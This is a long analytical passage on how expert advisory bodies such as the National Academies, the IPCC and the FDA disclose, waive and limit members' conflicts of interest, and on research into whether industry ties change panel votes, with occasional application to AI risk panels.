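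The Academies used about 5,500 experts on panels in 2016 and judged that 14 of them, or about one in 400, had a relevant conflict, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Krimsky and Schwab's rate for the crops committee was almost one in three. They had chosen a controversial committee on a subject with close industry links, so their rate is weak evidence about the Academies' other panels, but that choice probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

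A 2011 report from the Academies' Institute of Medicine was also disputed. It argued for wider access to pain relief while opioid abuse was rising in the United States. According to reports that POGO cited, nine of the panel's 19 members had financial or other ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of the study.

In April 2017, about a month after dismissing the crops study, the Academies decided to print conflicts in their published reports, show them to the reviewers of draft reports, and hold their own staff to the same declaration rules as panel members. Taylor reported that they were also reconsidering their financial thresholds and how they treated past ties. The immediate change was small, however, because it applied only to conflicts that the Academies themselves recognised. For 2016, it would have put 14 names into print, including none of the six from the crops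 committee.

The same gap appeared in 2021 with the committee on oversized drug vials. The Academies disclosed that two of the committee's 14 members had unavoidable conflicts. POGO found that at least seven others had current or past financial ties to drug companies, through board seats, consulting or company-funded research. The report did not mention these ties.

The September 2021 policy went much further by requiring the Academies to publish many ties that they do not consider conflicts. A similar committee's report today would disclose that a member had been a director of a drug company, but it might not disclose a scientist's unrestricted company grant if it was awarded on merit. Some of the funding that Krimsky and Schwab found may have been of this kind.

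POGO's letter later that year contained 11 recommendations, several of them about publicity:

- Members who are paid through a consulting firm should name the client behind the payment. A doctor could otherwise truthfully report fees from the firm when a drug company had supplied the money.
- The Academies should reject candidates whose confidentiality agreements prevent them from disclosing relevant work.
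- People who present evidence to a committee should declare their ties too. The vials report relied heavily on a presentation by a Harvard professor without mentioning that drug companies partly funded his programme.
- The Academies should publish nominees' ties during the 20 days in which the public can comment on a proposed committee, and leave them online permanently.
- Members should disclose all relevant past statements, without a five-year limit, and the Academies should summarise the positions taken.
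- Each report should list money that the Academies themselves have received from interested companies.

The proposal on nominees is the most useful, because people cannot object to a tie they do not know about, and the usual announcements contained only short biographies. The rule on consulting firms would also close a gap that honest candidates can fall into. Publishing every past statement is harder to justify, because a senior scientist may have made hundreds, and the few that matter could be hard to find among them. A ban on people with confidentiality agreements would exclude many expert witnesses and, on an AI panel, could exclude researchers who had tested unreleased models under such agreements.

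The last recommendation concerns the Academies' own financial ties, which no member's form would reveal. The Chronicle reported that Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each given the Academies between $1 million and $5 million. The crops report named the foundations and the government department that had paid for the study, but did not mention these general donations.

### Experiments on disclosure

According to the WHO's guidelines, publishing an expert's conflict of interest lets other people judge the expert's views more critically, though it does not remove the conflict. Experiments in behavioural economics suggest that people may still not be critical enough.

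For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar and paid them for accuracy. The estimators saw the jar briefly and from a distance, but each received a suggestion from an adviser, another student who could examine it closely. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if the estimate was high suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did.

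Disclosure therefore made the advice more biased. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount the advice, or because they feel that having warned the listener entitles them to put their own interests first. The estimators did discount the advice more after the warning, but not enough to offset the exaggeration, so they ended up worse off.

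In three experiments with real money, reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the person they were advising. Advisers who expected disclosure were more likely to refuse the incentive, and could then report that they had no conflict. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

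None of these experiments involved a scientific panel, and their results may apply only partly to one. A student advising a stranger about the coins in a jar has little reputation to lose, and the stranger cannot inspect the jar. A panel member has to persuade colleagues who know the subject and can ask for her evidence, so they are better placed to resist exaggeration, though they may be too polite to do so. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people were sometimes more likely to follow advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict, even though they trusted it less, because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of bias. The pressure fell when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. This is an argument for having the chair read out members' interests, as the WHO does, and for secret ballots.

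Readers of a consensus report face no such pressure, but unlike the estimators, they cannot tell what to discount, because they do not know which sentences the member with the conflict influenced. An expert elicitation is closer to the coin experiment, because each expert's number stays separate. But an expert who expects the organiser to give her estimate less weight has the same reason to exaggerate as the advisers had.

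Sah and Loewenstein's more hopeful result depends on whether people can avoid the conflict. A professor can turn down a consulting contract, but an engineer at an AI company would have to leave her job. The professor also has to know before she signs that she will have to disclose the contract. She can know this if there is a permanent register like the European Medicines Agency's, but a form sent with an invitation to join a panel may reach her after she has taken the money.

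## Exclusion, waivers and limited roles

A candidate with a conflict of interest may still be able to join a panel by giving up the interest or stepping aside from the decisions it affects. If neither is enough, the advisory body can make an exception for her, let her inform the panel without helping it decide, or turn her down. Advisory bodies differ mainly in how readily they make exceptions and in whether they have any role between full member and outsider.

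### Giving up the interest or stepping aside

When IPCC reviewers think someone has a conflict of interest, they must explore with that person ways to resolve it, such as giving up the interest (divestment) or withdrawing from the decisions it affects (recusal).

Divestment is simpler than managing a conflict because it removes the conflict. Only current interests count as conflicts at the IPCC and the National Academies, so a scientist who sells her shares can join a panel the next day. Some ties are harder to give up than shares. A consultant who gives up a contract may lose much of her income, and an employee would have to resign.

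Recusal works best when a panel's task divides into separate decisions. A committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often discusses a single drug or device at a meeting, so a member who owns shares in the manufacturer can miss that meeting and attend the next. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the FDA recused members 15 times at 17 meetings of the committees that review opioid painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025. That was about 3 percent of the members invited, who averaged about 29 per meeting. The FDA also let members take part seven times despite a relationship that might have made them look partial.

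Recusal is harder to apply to part of a consensus report, because an author who leaves the room while her colleagues settle one finding may already have drafted the summary of evidence behind it. The IPCC tries to prevent one such overlap of roles through a policy that people who prepared a report should avoid being in a position to approve its text on behalf of a government.

### Exceptions at the National Academies and the IPCC

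Under the 2021 policy, the exception that the National Academies make for "unavoidable" conflicts applies only when they have not been able to find anyone else who:

- has the specific expertise and experience that the committee requires
- is available to serve
- does not also have a conflict

The Academies must disclose the conflict when they form the committee, post it on their website and record it in the committee's report.

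This test depends on whether substitutes are available, not on the size of the conflict. A scientist with $20,000 of shares in a company and the company's chief executive would pass or fail on the same grounds. The result therefore depends heavily on how narrowly staff describe the expertise they need. A committee on drug packaging that needs a pharmacist could choose from thousands of people, but if it needs someone who has recently run a factory that fills vials, most candidates will have ties to drug companies. The policy does not specify how hard staff must search, how many members may have unavoidable conflicts, or whether such a member may chair the committee.

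The exception for a sponsor's employees is stricter than the test for an unavoidable conflict, which has no condition about appearances. Even an employee with unique expertise and no part in the sponsor's decisions may serve only if no law prohibits it and it would not compromise the committee's independence, or appear to. The same conditions apply to the owners, directors and trustees of a private sponsor. If an AI developer paid for a study of its own safeguards, one of its engineers could hardly serve without appearing to compromise the committee's independence, even if she had unique expertise.

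The IPCC makes exceptions only for authors. Candidates for its elected leadership are ineligible if they cannot resolve a conflict. An author who cannot resolve a conflict may stay in "exceptional circumstances" if her contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict without harm to the report. The leaders of her working group should refer the case to the conflict-of-interest committee, which decides and must publish the conflict and its reasons for tolerating it. Unlike the Academies' staff, the committee must consider the likely harm to the report as well as the shortage of experts.

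An author can ask the conflict-of-interest committee to review a ruling by her working group's leaders. Anyone who disagrees with the committee's ruling can appeal to the IPCC Bureau, which considers the case at its next session. The original ruling applies in the meantime, so an author could miss months of drafting even if she wins. The appeal is not fully independent, because the committee's elected members also sit on the Bureau and the policy does not bar them from hearing appeals against their own rulings. The IPCC has reported few conflicts, so these procedures seem to have had little use so far.

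### Waivers at the FDA

The FDA has much more experience with exceptions. Its committees advise on questions such as whether to approve a new drug, and their voting members count as government employees while they serve. A criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, forbids government employees to take part in matters that affect their own finances unless they have an exemption or a waiver. The FDA can grant a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity, or if the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. A limited waiver lets the member join the discussion but not vote.

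Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, examined 46 waivers that the FDA had given to 32 committee members in 2005 and 2006. All three worked for Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm that the FDA had hired. In 85 percent of cases, the FDA had justified the waiver by the need for the member's services. The median conflict was worth $14,500, but 17 percent were worth more than $50,000. Members had ties to the manufacturer's competitors far more often than to the manufacturer itself. A tie to a competitor is no safer, since a shareholder in a rival company may gain if the FDA rejects the drug.

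Goozner and Maudlin (2006), in *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies*, reported that virtually every FDA advisory panel included scientists with conflict-of-interest waivers and that these scientists were the majority on some panels. The study came from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a health advocacy group. In 2005, after a controversy over a panel on painkillers, Congress required the FDA to post waivers online at least 15 days before a meeting.

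Congress went further in 2007, allowing waivers only where a committee needed them to obtain essential expertise and capping the number the FDA could issue each year. It removed the cap in 2012. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* noted that up to 24 percent of committee seats had been vacant that year, and predicted that removing the cap might do more to fill them than to change the agency's practice.

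Waivers have remained much rarer than they were in 2006. The FDA granted 23 in fiscal year 2023 and 12 in 2024, when they covered less than 3 percent of participants, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*. At the 16 meetings that Ackerley and colleagues sampled, 23 percent of participants had waivers, but that figure overstates the rate across the FDA because the sample included only meetings at which at least one regular member had a waiver. The ten meetings in 2024 that involved any waivers are a fairer comparison. They averaged 1.2 waivers each, against almost four in the earlier sample. Half of the 2024 waivers went to the committee on cancer drugs.

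The vacancy rate was still 21 percent in 2023 and 28 percent in 2024, after the cap on waivers had ended, so something other than the cap must be keeping many seats empty.

The FDA must now publish the type and size of each interest it waives, and its reasons. It has not published the criteria it uses to decide whether members have conflicts and whether they may take part. In March 2026, GAO found that the agency had not finalised its guidance on this, more than 13 years after a law required it. Outsiders can therefore read why one member received a waiver but cannot easily tell whether the FDA treated another member with a similar interest the same way. The FDA's parent department agreed with GAO's recommendation to set a date for the guidance and to publish the criteria in the meantime.

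The FDA's current leadership has focused on the industry's own seats. Many of the agency's committees have a representative who speaks for manufacturers, has no vote and is exempt from the conflict rules. In April 2025 the commissioner, citing low public trust, announced that the FDA would remove these representatives wherever the law allowed. Federal law requires one on certain committees, including those for new drugs. Because the representatives cannot vote and openly represent industry, removing them will probably change how the committees look more than the advice they give.

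A decline in the number of meetings may matter more. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 38 meetings in 2024 but only 11 between January and November 6, 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cited analysts who largely blamed the decline on a September 2025 decision to phase out committee reviews of individual drug applications. The FDA also held five "expert panels" in 2025, and its officials told GAO that these were not subject to FACA. An agency can thus reduce its waivers without finding more experts who have no conflicts, by taking advice in another forum or by not asking for it.

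### Roles that separate knowledge from judgment

The exceptions described so far, apart from a limited waiver, let the person serve as a full member. Some bodies have instead created roles for people whose knowledge a panel needs but whose judgment it would rather not rely on.

The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes working groups to judge whether a substance can cause cancer. The preamble to its *Monographs* allows an expert with a conflict of interest to attend as an "invited specialist". For example, a chemist who works for a solvent manufacturer could explain how factory workers come into contact with the solvent and answer the group's questions. She could not draft any text that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the evaluation.

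The separation is imperfect because the specialist can still influence the people who decide. If the chemist persuades them that workers in an important study had little contact with the solvent, they may give that study less weight. But they know why she has no part in the evaluation, and they can check her claim with someone else.

Panels that write clinical guidelines more often manage conflicts by limiting how many members have them. A panel may need surgeons, for example, even if they earn much of their income from an operation it could recommend. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the Academies' Institute of Medicine advised that members with conflicts should be a minority, which would allow up to seven on a panel of 15, and that none of them should chair or co-chair the panel. It also called on members to sell investments in affected companies and stop marketing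 for them.

This prevents those members from outvoting the others, but not from persuading them. If the seven are the only specialists in the room, the other eight may accept their reading of the evidence. A chair without conflicts helps because the chair shapes the agenda and decides who speaks. The stricter rule that Guyatt, Akl and their colleagues proposed would keep members with important conflicts out of the decision. The Academies have not adopted the Institute's limits for their own committees, but they rely on exclusion to keep the number of conflicts low.

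In earthquake research, the usual concern is a scientist's attachment to her own model. Two large studies in the 1980s had produced very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) concluded in 1997 that much of the difficulty lay in how such studies used their experts, and it proposed a procedure with separate roles:

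- A proponent argues for a particular model, for example of how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake.
- A resource expert supplies data or specialist knowledge.
- An evaluator questions the proponents, compares the models and judges how much weight each deserves.
- Peer reviewers check that the evaluators have considered the full range of defensible views.

The weights can change the result considerably. Suppose three models put the annual chance of dangerous shaking at a site at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who weights them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gets 0.00033, or about 1 in 3,000. If the proponent of the most pessimistic model trusted only her own work, her answer would be about three times as high. The SSHAC procedure lets her argue for her model as strongly as she can, but as a proponent she does not set its weight.

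One person may act as a proponent in one workshop and an evaluator later, as long as everyone knows which role she is in. This is a reasonable way to handle intellectual attachment, since a seismologist can learn to argue against her own model. It is less suitable for financial conflicts, because she keeps her financial interests when she changes roles. An expert elicitation on AI risk could use the same roles but limit employees of AI companies to acting as proponents or resource experts.

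The FDA has a simpler limited role for guest speakers, who present research to a committee without joining it. The agency also reviews their interests, but GAO found that it did not publish how it decided which speakers had conflicts or whether they could take part.

### Whether strict exclusion costs expertise

The main objection to strict exclusion is that it removes the people who know most. *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas, 2005) calls this the "shared pool" dilemma, because government committees and companies draw on the same scientists. In 2008, GAO interviewed FDA staff and former committee members, who generally agreed that the FDA and industry wanted the same experts. Staff also considered word of mouth the best way to recruit members, although it could produce only a limited number of nominations. Some of the shortage of experts without conflicts may therefore have resulted from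 how the FDA recruited.

Ackerley and colleagues tried to measure the cost. They scored 124 regular committee members on four indicators: total years of experience, years of clinical experience, number of publications, and h-index (a scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each). They converted each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula

(member's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

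and averaged the four results. Publications ranged from 0 to 722, for example, so a member with 361 scored 0.5 on that indicator.

Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on the index and those without averaged 0.31, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Members with waivers had published more (233 items on average, against 149) and had about three more years of experience. But the index measures the length and productivity of a career, not knowledge of the drug under discussion. The size of a member's conflict was unrelated to their score.

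Ackerley and colleagues also ran a more direct test by looking for replacements. For the four meetings with the most waivers, they searched publication databases and websites for people who could replace the 17 regular members who had waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, at least three for each member. Most scored at least 0.40 on a version of the index that left out clinical experience. By contrast, five of the 17 members had scored below 0.31, the average for members without waivers. These five may have had specialised knowledge that the index didn't measure, or perhaps the FDA could have done without them.

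FDA staff then searched the candidates' publications for statements about their finances. Thirty-two candidates had disclosed direct financial ties to drug companies, five had indirect support from companies, and 30 had stated no conflicts. Staff found no information on the other three. In principle, the 30 without stated conflicts could have replaced the members who had waivers in every field except pharmacology.

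The search missed some conflicts, however. When staff applied it to the 17 members known to have conflicts, they found direct ties for only 11. If they missed the same share among the candidates, the 32 disclosures would correspond to about 49 people with conflicts, leaving about 21 of the 70 without one. That is still more than 17, but the estimate is rough, and some fields had only one apparently suitable candidate. Nobody asked any of the 70 whether they would serve.

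Ackerley and colleagues concluded that the prospect of panels without conflicts was "speculative" and that recruiting them would cost more and could delay decisions. Consumer groups interpreted the same data differently and wrote to the FDA's commissioner that the agency could easily find qualified experts without conflicts, according to Drug Store News' *Interest groups dispute study on FDA conflict-of-interest waivers* (2007). CSPI, which signed the letter, claimed that the data showed "just the opposite" of what the FDA had said, according to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007).

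The consumer groups overstated how easy it would be to find advisers without conflicts, since the study had not established that enough candidates were available in each field. But the FDA's case was weaker than its consultants suggested. Eighty-eight hours was a modest amount of time to search for candidates for four meetings on drug safety, and the search produced many plausible names. The FDA also had an interest in the result. It paid for the study, and its staff helped write the part about the candidates' conflicts.

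In more recent figures, conflicts appear to be only a small part of the FDA's recruitment problem. In fiscal year 2024, the agency contacted 762 people about serving at particular meetings. Conflicts kept out 49 of them, or 6.4 percent (the report's summary says 5 percent), while 264 did not serve for other reasons. The rules may exclude more experts than these figures show, because some with obvious conflicts may never be approached or may decline without giving the reason. Still, an agency could improve its committees more by persuading busy people to attend than by granting more waivers.

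Federal vaccine panels are further evidence that conflicts can become rare. According to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members*, the share of members reporting a conflict on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's main vaccine panel fell from 42.8 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. The USC Schaeffer Center, whose researchers produced these figures, reported that members' income from vaccine makers had almost disappeared. The data come from members' own reports and do not show whether the panel lost expertise over that period.

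Any harm also depends on whom a rule excludes. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, later barred scientists who held its research grants, a rule that mainly affected academics.

### Exceptions that need no waiver

Critics reply that exceptions become routine, and the FDA's record before 2007 supports this. Goozner and Maudlin made a similar charge against the National Academies. Using public sources, they examined 21 committees with 320 members and found that at least 56 members, or 18 percent, had a direct conflict, defined as a financial tie within the previous five years to a company or industry group with a stake in the study. Forty-three percent had some tie to industry, whether or not it was relevant to the study.

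These figures do not describe the Academies as a whole, because CSPI did not pick the committees at random, and most dealt with health or environmental regulation, where companies have a lot at stake. The five-year test was also stricter than the Academies' own. But public sources probably missed some ties.

Few of the 56 seem to have served under a formal exception. In the cases CSPI described in detail, the Academies had usually decided there was no conflict. Richard Hynes, who chaired a committee on guidelines for stem-cell research, sat on a scientific board at Genentech, a biotechnology company with research in the field. Staff said this was not a conflict because the committee was dealing with ethical questions that would affect all companies alike. David Bellinger joined a committee on the benefits and risks of seafood after working on a study partly funded by the tuna industry. Staff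 said he had no conflict because he had finished the study before the committee began.

Richard Bull was a member of a third committee, on the pollutant perchlorate. The Academies said that his industry work had ended, but they made him resign after it emerged that he had co-written a new report for defence contractors that called trace amounts of the chemical harmless.

The number of formal exceptions depends on what each body counts as a conflict, so it is a poor measure of how many members have industry ties. Granting a waiver requires someone to record the interest and justify the decision, but staff who decide that a tie is not a conflict may not have to explain why.

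Goozner and Maudlin recommended that the Academies publish a waiver, with reasons, before the first meeting of any committee that included someone with a conflict. They also proposed banning members who failed to disclose relevant information, perhaps for three years. Under the 2021 policy, the Academies would probably have to disclose Bellinger's past funding unless it was unrestricted and awarded on merit. They could still decide that an adviser to a biotechnology company had no conflict in a study of ethical guidelines, if they believed the guidelines would not directly and predictably affect the company's finances.

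## Whether conflicts change what panels conclude

A count of members with industry ties does not show whether those members changed the advice. Most research on that question concerns the FDA, because its drug committees vote and the transcripts record members' votes and many of their ties. Consensus reports from the National Academies or the IPCC contain no such record.

### Votes for and against drugs

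*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) studied 221 meetings of FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Members voted yes or no on a particular drug at 76 of them. Within each meeting, the study compared the votes of members who had disclosed a financial tie with the votes of those who had not, so both groups had judged the same drug on the same evidence. It left out unanimous votes and meetings where nobody had a conflict, since neither can show a difference between the groups.

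| Member's tie | Meetings compared | Relative risk of voting for the drug | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

A relative risk of 1.10 means that if 60 percent of members without ties voted for a drug, 66 percent of those with ties did. The interval for ties to the drug's maker is so wide that the data fit a strong bias either for or against the drug.

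The result for competitors is odd, because a rival's consultant should have a reason to vote against the drug. A simulation produced the same result. If members with ties to competitors had voted like their colleagues, they would have cast about 29.5 favourable votes (interval 23.5 to 34.5), but they cast 36. Lurie and his colleagues suggested that any industry tie may reflect a friendly attitude to industry in general. They also thought the FDA might have screened out the more serious ties to the drug's maker, leaving only mild ones to study.

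Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had far more data: 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members who had ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. Her results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote with the odds for members who had no ties:

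- Members with ties only to the drug's maker had an odds ratio of 1.49 (p = 0.03).
- Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16 (p = 0.48).
- Members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had an odds ratio of 4.97 (p = 0.005).

If 60 percent of members without ties supported a drug, these ratios would mean support of about 69, 64 and 88 percent. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, later put the overall effect of a tie to the drug's maker at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

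The type of tie seems to matter. Owning part of the company or giving paid talks for it also went with more favourable votes, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016). This supports treating an advisory post as seriously as a shareholding, which the National Academies do not quite do, since they let an unpaid scientific adviser serve. But the estimate for advisory boards is imprecise. The p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 15, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

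### Whether ties to rival firms cancel out

Pham-Kanter concluded that there was bias among members tied only to the drug's maker but not among those also tied to its competitors. A scientist who works for several companies may therefore be a safer panel member than one who works for a single company, because she depends less on any one client. She may also know more about the alternatives to the drug.

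However, the evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than it looks. The p-values imply intervals of roughly 1.04 to 2.14 for members tied only to the maker and 0.77 to 1.75 for members tied to both. These intervals overlap so much that the two groups could have had the same bias.

The studies also don't support seating one company's consultant beside a rival's so that their biases cancel out. This would work only if ties to competitors made members vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues found the opposite, and Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias in either direction. If members with industry ties tend to favour industry, adding the rival's consultant makes the panel more lopsided. The case for offsetting is even weaker when a panel advises on a rule for a whole industry, because rival companies may all gain from a lenient one.

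### Later studies of the FDA

Several later studies found no effect on votes, but most were too small to rule out the one Pham-Kanter reported. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined 476 votes at 34 meetings from 1998 to 2018. Only 33 of those votes came from members with ties to the drug's maker. The odds ratio for such ties was 1.18, with an interval of 0.56 to 2.39, which includes Pham-Kanter's 1.49. Members with conflicts cast 32 percent of the votes in the late 1990s and about 10 percent after 2015, so the question is becoming harder to study at the FDA.

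Lurie returned to the subject after he joined the FDA. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, examined ties that might make a member look partial but that the criminal law on financial conflicts does not cover. In testimony published by CSPI (2024), Lurie said he and his co-authors had found no association between these ties and votes between 2008 and 2014. He called this reassuring but added that the study "was not highly powered".

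Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval when conflicts were defined by the FDA's own narrow measure, but significantly less likely when a broader measure was used. Because the result changes direction with the definition, it is a poor basis for a rule about industry ties in general.

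The most recent systematic review, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, covered 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts affect members' votes.

### Clinical guidelines and committee reports

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines and other documents* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined studies from across medicine to test whether documents recommended a drug or device more often when their authors had financial conflicts.

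For clinical guidelines, the relative risk was 1.26 (interval 0.93 to 1.69), based on four studies of 86 guidelines. For advisory committee reports, it was 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45), based on four studies of 629 reports. Both intervals include 1, the value that indicates no difference. The combined relative risk for guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews was 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44).

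Nejstgaard and her colleagues took this as evidence that financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* describes the influence of conflicts on guidelines as still uncertain. That caution seems right for guidelines taken alone. The combined result is more precise, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and an opinion piece by one doctor is a poor guide to how a panel behaves. The committee figure probably rests partly on the same FDA votes as the studies above, so it isn't independent confirmation of them.

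The review found only one study of a non-financial interest. In that study, guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening (risk ratio 2.10, confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). The study covered only 12 guidelines, so it does little to settle the dispute over whether a scientist's professional commitments can be a conflict of interest.

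### Why ties and votes may go together

A company hiring a doctor as a consultant will probably choose one who already thinks well of its products, so she might have voted for them even if the company had never hired her.

Suppose a field has 100 specialists. Fifty are enthusiasts, who vote for a typical new drug 80 percent of the time, and 50 are sceptics, who do so 40 percent of the time. A company hires 20 of the enthusiasts as consultants, and they still vote for new drugs 80 percent of the time. The other 80 specialists, 30 enthusiasts and 50 sceptics, do so 55 percent of the time on average. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 25 percentage points even though the payments had no effect on votes.

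Members of the public who speak at FDA meetings show how strong such selection can be. Gentilini and colleagues found that speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. But in the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, companies had flown in speakers on 47 occasions, and companies have little reason to pay for critics to attend.

The choice of remedy depends on whether ties change experts' opinions or merely reveal them. If a consulting contract changes a scientist's judgment, ending it before she joins the panel may help. If the company hired her because of her views, she will bring the same views to the panel even after the contract ends. In that case, either excluding her or adding a member sceptical of her views would change the panel's mix of opinions.

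Panel members with industry ties also tend to have more expertise. In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara tried to separate the two with a statistical model of FDA votes. Members with ties were more likely to support a drug, but they were also more skilled, meaning that their votes followed the evidence more closely. In the model, removing the ties changed the probability of a favourable vote only slightly. This estimate depends on the model because nobody can observe how the same members would have voted without their ties.

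Conflicts may be more common in fields where companies are developing many good drugs, and committees in those fields would then approve more drugs whatever their members' ties. Nejstgaard and colleagues found a risk of this kind of distortion in 15 of the 21 studies they reviewed. Comparing members within one meeting, as Lurie and colleagues did, avoids this problem but does not show why a company chose one member and not another.

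Undeclared ties create an error in the other direction, because researchers count the people who have them as free of conflicts, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that at 38 percent of 234 FDA committee meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. Representatives often did not disclose these links at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the links affected votes.

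### Judging votes without a correct answer

Even if ties changed votes, they might have made the votes better or worse. If members with ties support a drug more often and the drug is good, they are right more often. Researchers rarely know which drugs should have been approved, so they have looked for other ways to judge the votes.

In an earlier version of their work, Cooper and Golec compared committees' recommendations with the FDA's final decisions and with stock-market predictions. According to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds "Conflicts of Interest" Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee Votes* (2015), positive recommendations matched these benchmarks more often when the committee included members with conflicts. But matching either benchmark doesn't show that a recommendation was right. The FDA hears the committee's advice before it decides, and fully follows it 84 percent of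 the time. Investors try to predict whether the FDA will approve a drug rather than judge whether it should.

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimated accuracy indirectly from FDA meetings held between 2007 and 2020. They used software to score how far presenters' answers supported each product, and then modelled how members updated their beliefs. In the model, a member votes for approval if

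log(p / (1 − p)) ≥ v

where p is the probability she gives to the product being safe and effective, and v reflects how much worse she considers a wrong approval than a wrong rejection. If she thinks a wrong approval is three times as bad, v is log 3 and she needs a probability of at least 75 percent.

The estimated chance of a correct recommendation was above 80 percent for seven of the 15 committees and below 50 percent for four. Those four did very well at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, but badly at the other. This was almost entirely because of which errors the members preferred to avoid, not the quality of their information. Replacing members with government scientists or people from leading research institutions helped in some simulations and not in others. The study did not test the effect of financial ties, but it gives no reason to expect that changing the members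 would improve every committee.

### Whether exclusion would change the result

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes at the 43 meetings where at least one member had a conflict, leaving out the members with conflicts. The recount made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favourable at eight. It did not change the majority at any. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that none of the results at 221 meetings would have changed, but most of those meetings had either no suitable vote or no member with a conflict to remove.

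The smaller margins are weak evidence of bias. If a committee supports a drug by 12 votes to none and three members have conflicts, excluding their votes cuts the margin to nine, even though they voted like everyone else. Many of the actual votes were unanimous.

Excluding members with conflicts can change a close result. At a 2005 meeting on the safety of three painkillers, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent among members without conflicts. Without the votes of the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues did not include this meeting because it fell outside the period they studied.

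Such cases are probably rare at the FDA because few members have conflicts. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13 percent of participants reported one, which is fewer than two people on a committee of 13. Even if each was 10 percentage points more likely to vote for a drug, the drug's expected vote count would rise by less than 0.2. With nine conflicted members, it would rise by about 0.9. The FDA's experience is therefore a poor guide to a panel on which most members have conflicts.

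Recounting old votes without the excluded members also assumes that they had not persuaded anyone and that nobody would replace them. Cooper and Golec found that after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise on the committees fell sharply and members voted for approval *more* often. This shows that an agency cannot predict the effect of exclusion from a recount. It does not prove that exclusion caused the change, because the mix of drugs may have changed too, and the FDA has also switched from sequential to simultaneous voting.

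### A majority and an average

Evidence that conflicts rarely change a majority is of little use for judging panels that average their members' probabilities. Suppose nine experts, three of them with ties to the developer, estimate the chance that an AI system's safeguards will fail within a year. Each considers the safeguards adequate if that chance is below 10 percent.

| Case | Estimates without ties (%) | Estimates with ties (%) | Vote that safeguards are adequate | Average (%) |
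|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties have no influence | 2, 4, 6, 8, 20, 30 | 5, 8, 15 | 6 to 3 | 10.9 |
| Ties lower the estimates | 2, 4, 6, 8, 20, 30 | 1, 2, 5 | 7 to 2 | 8.7 |
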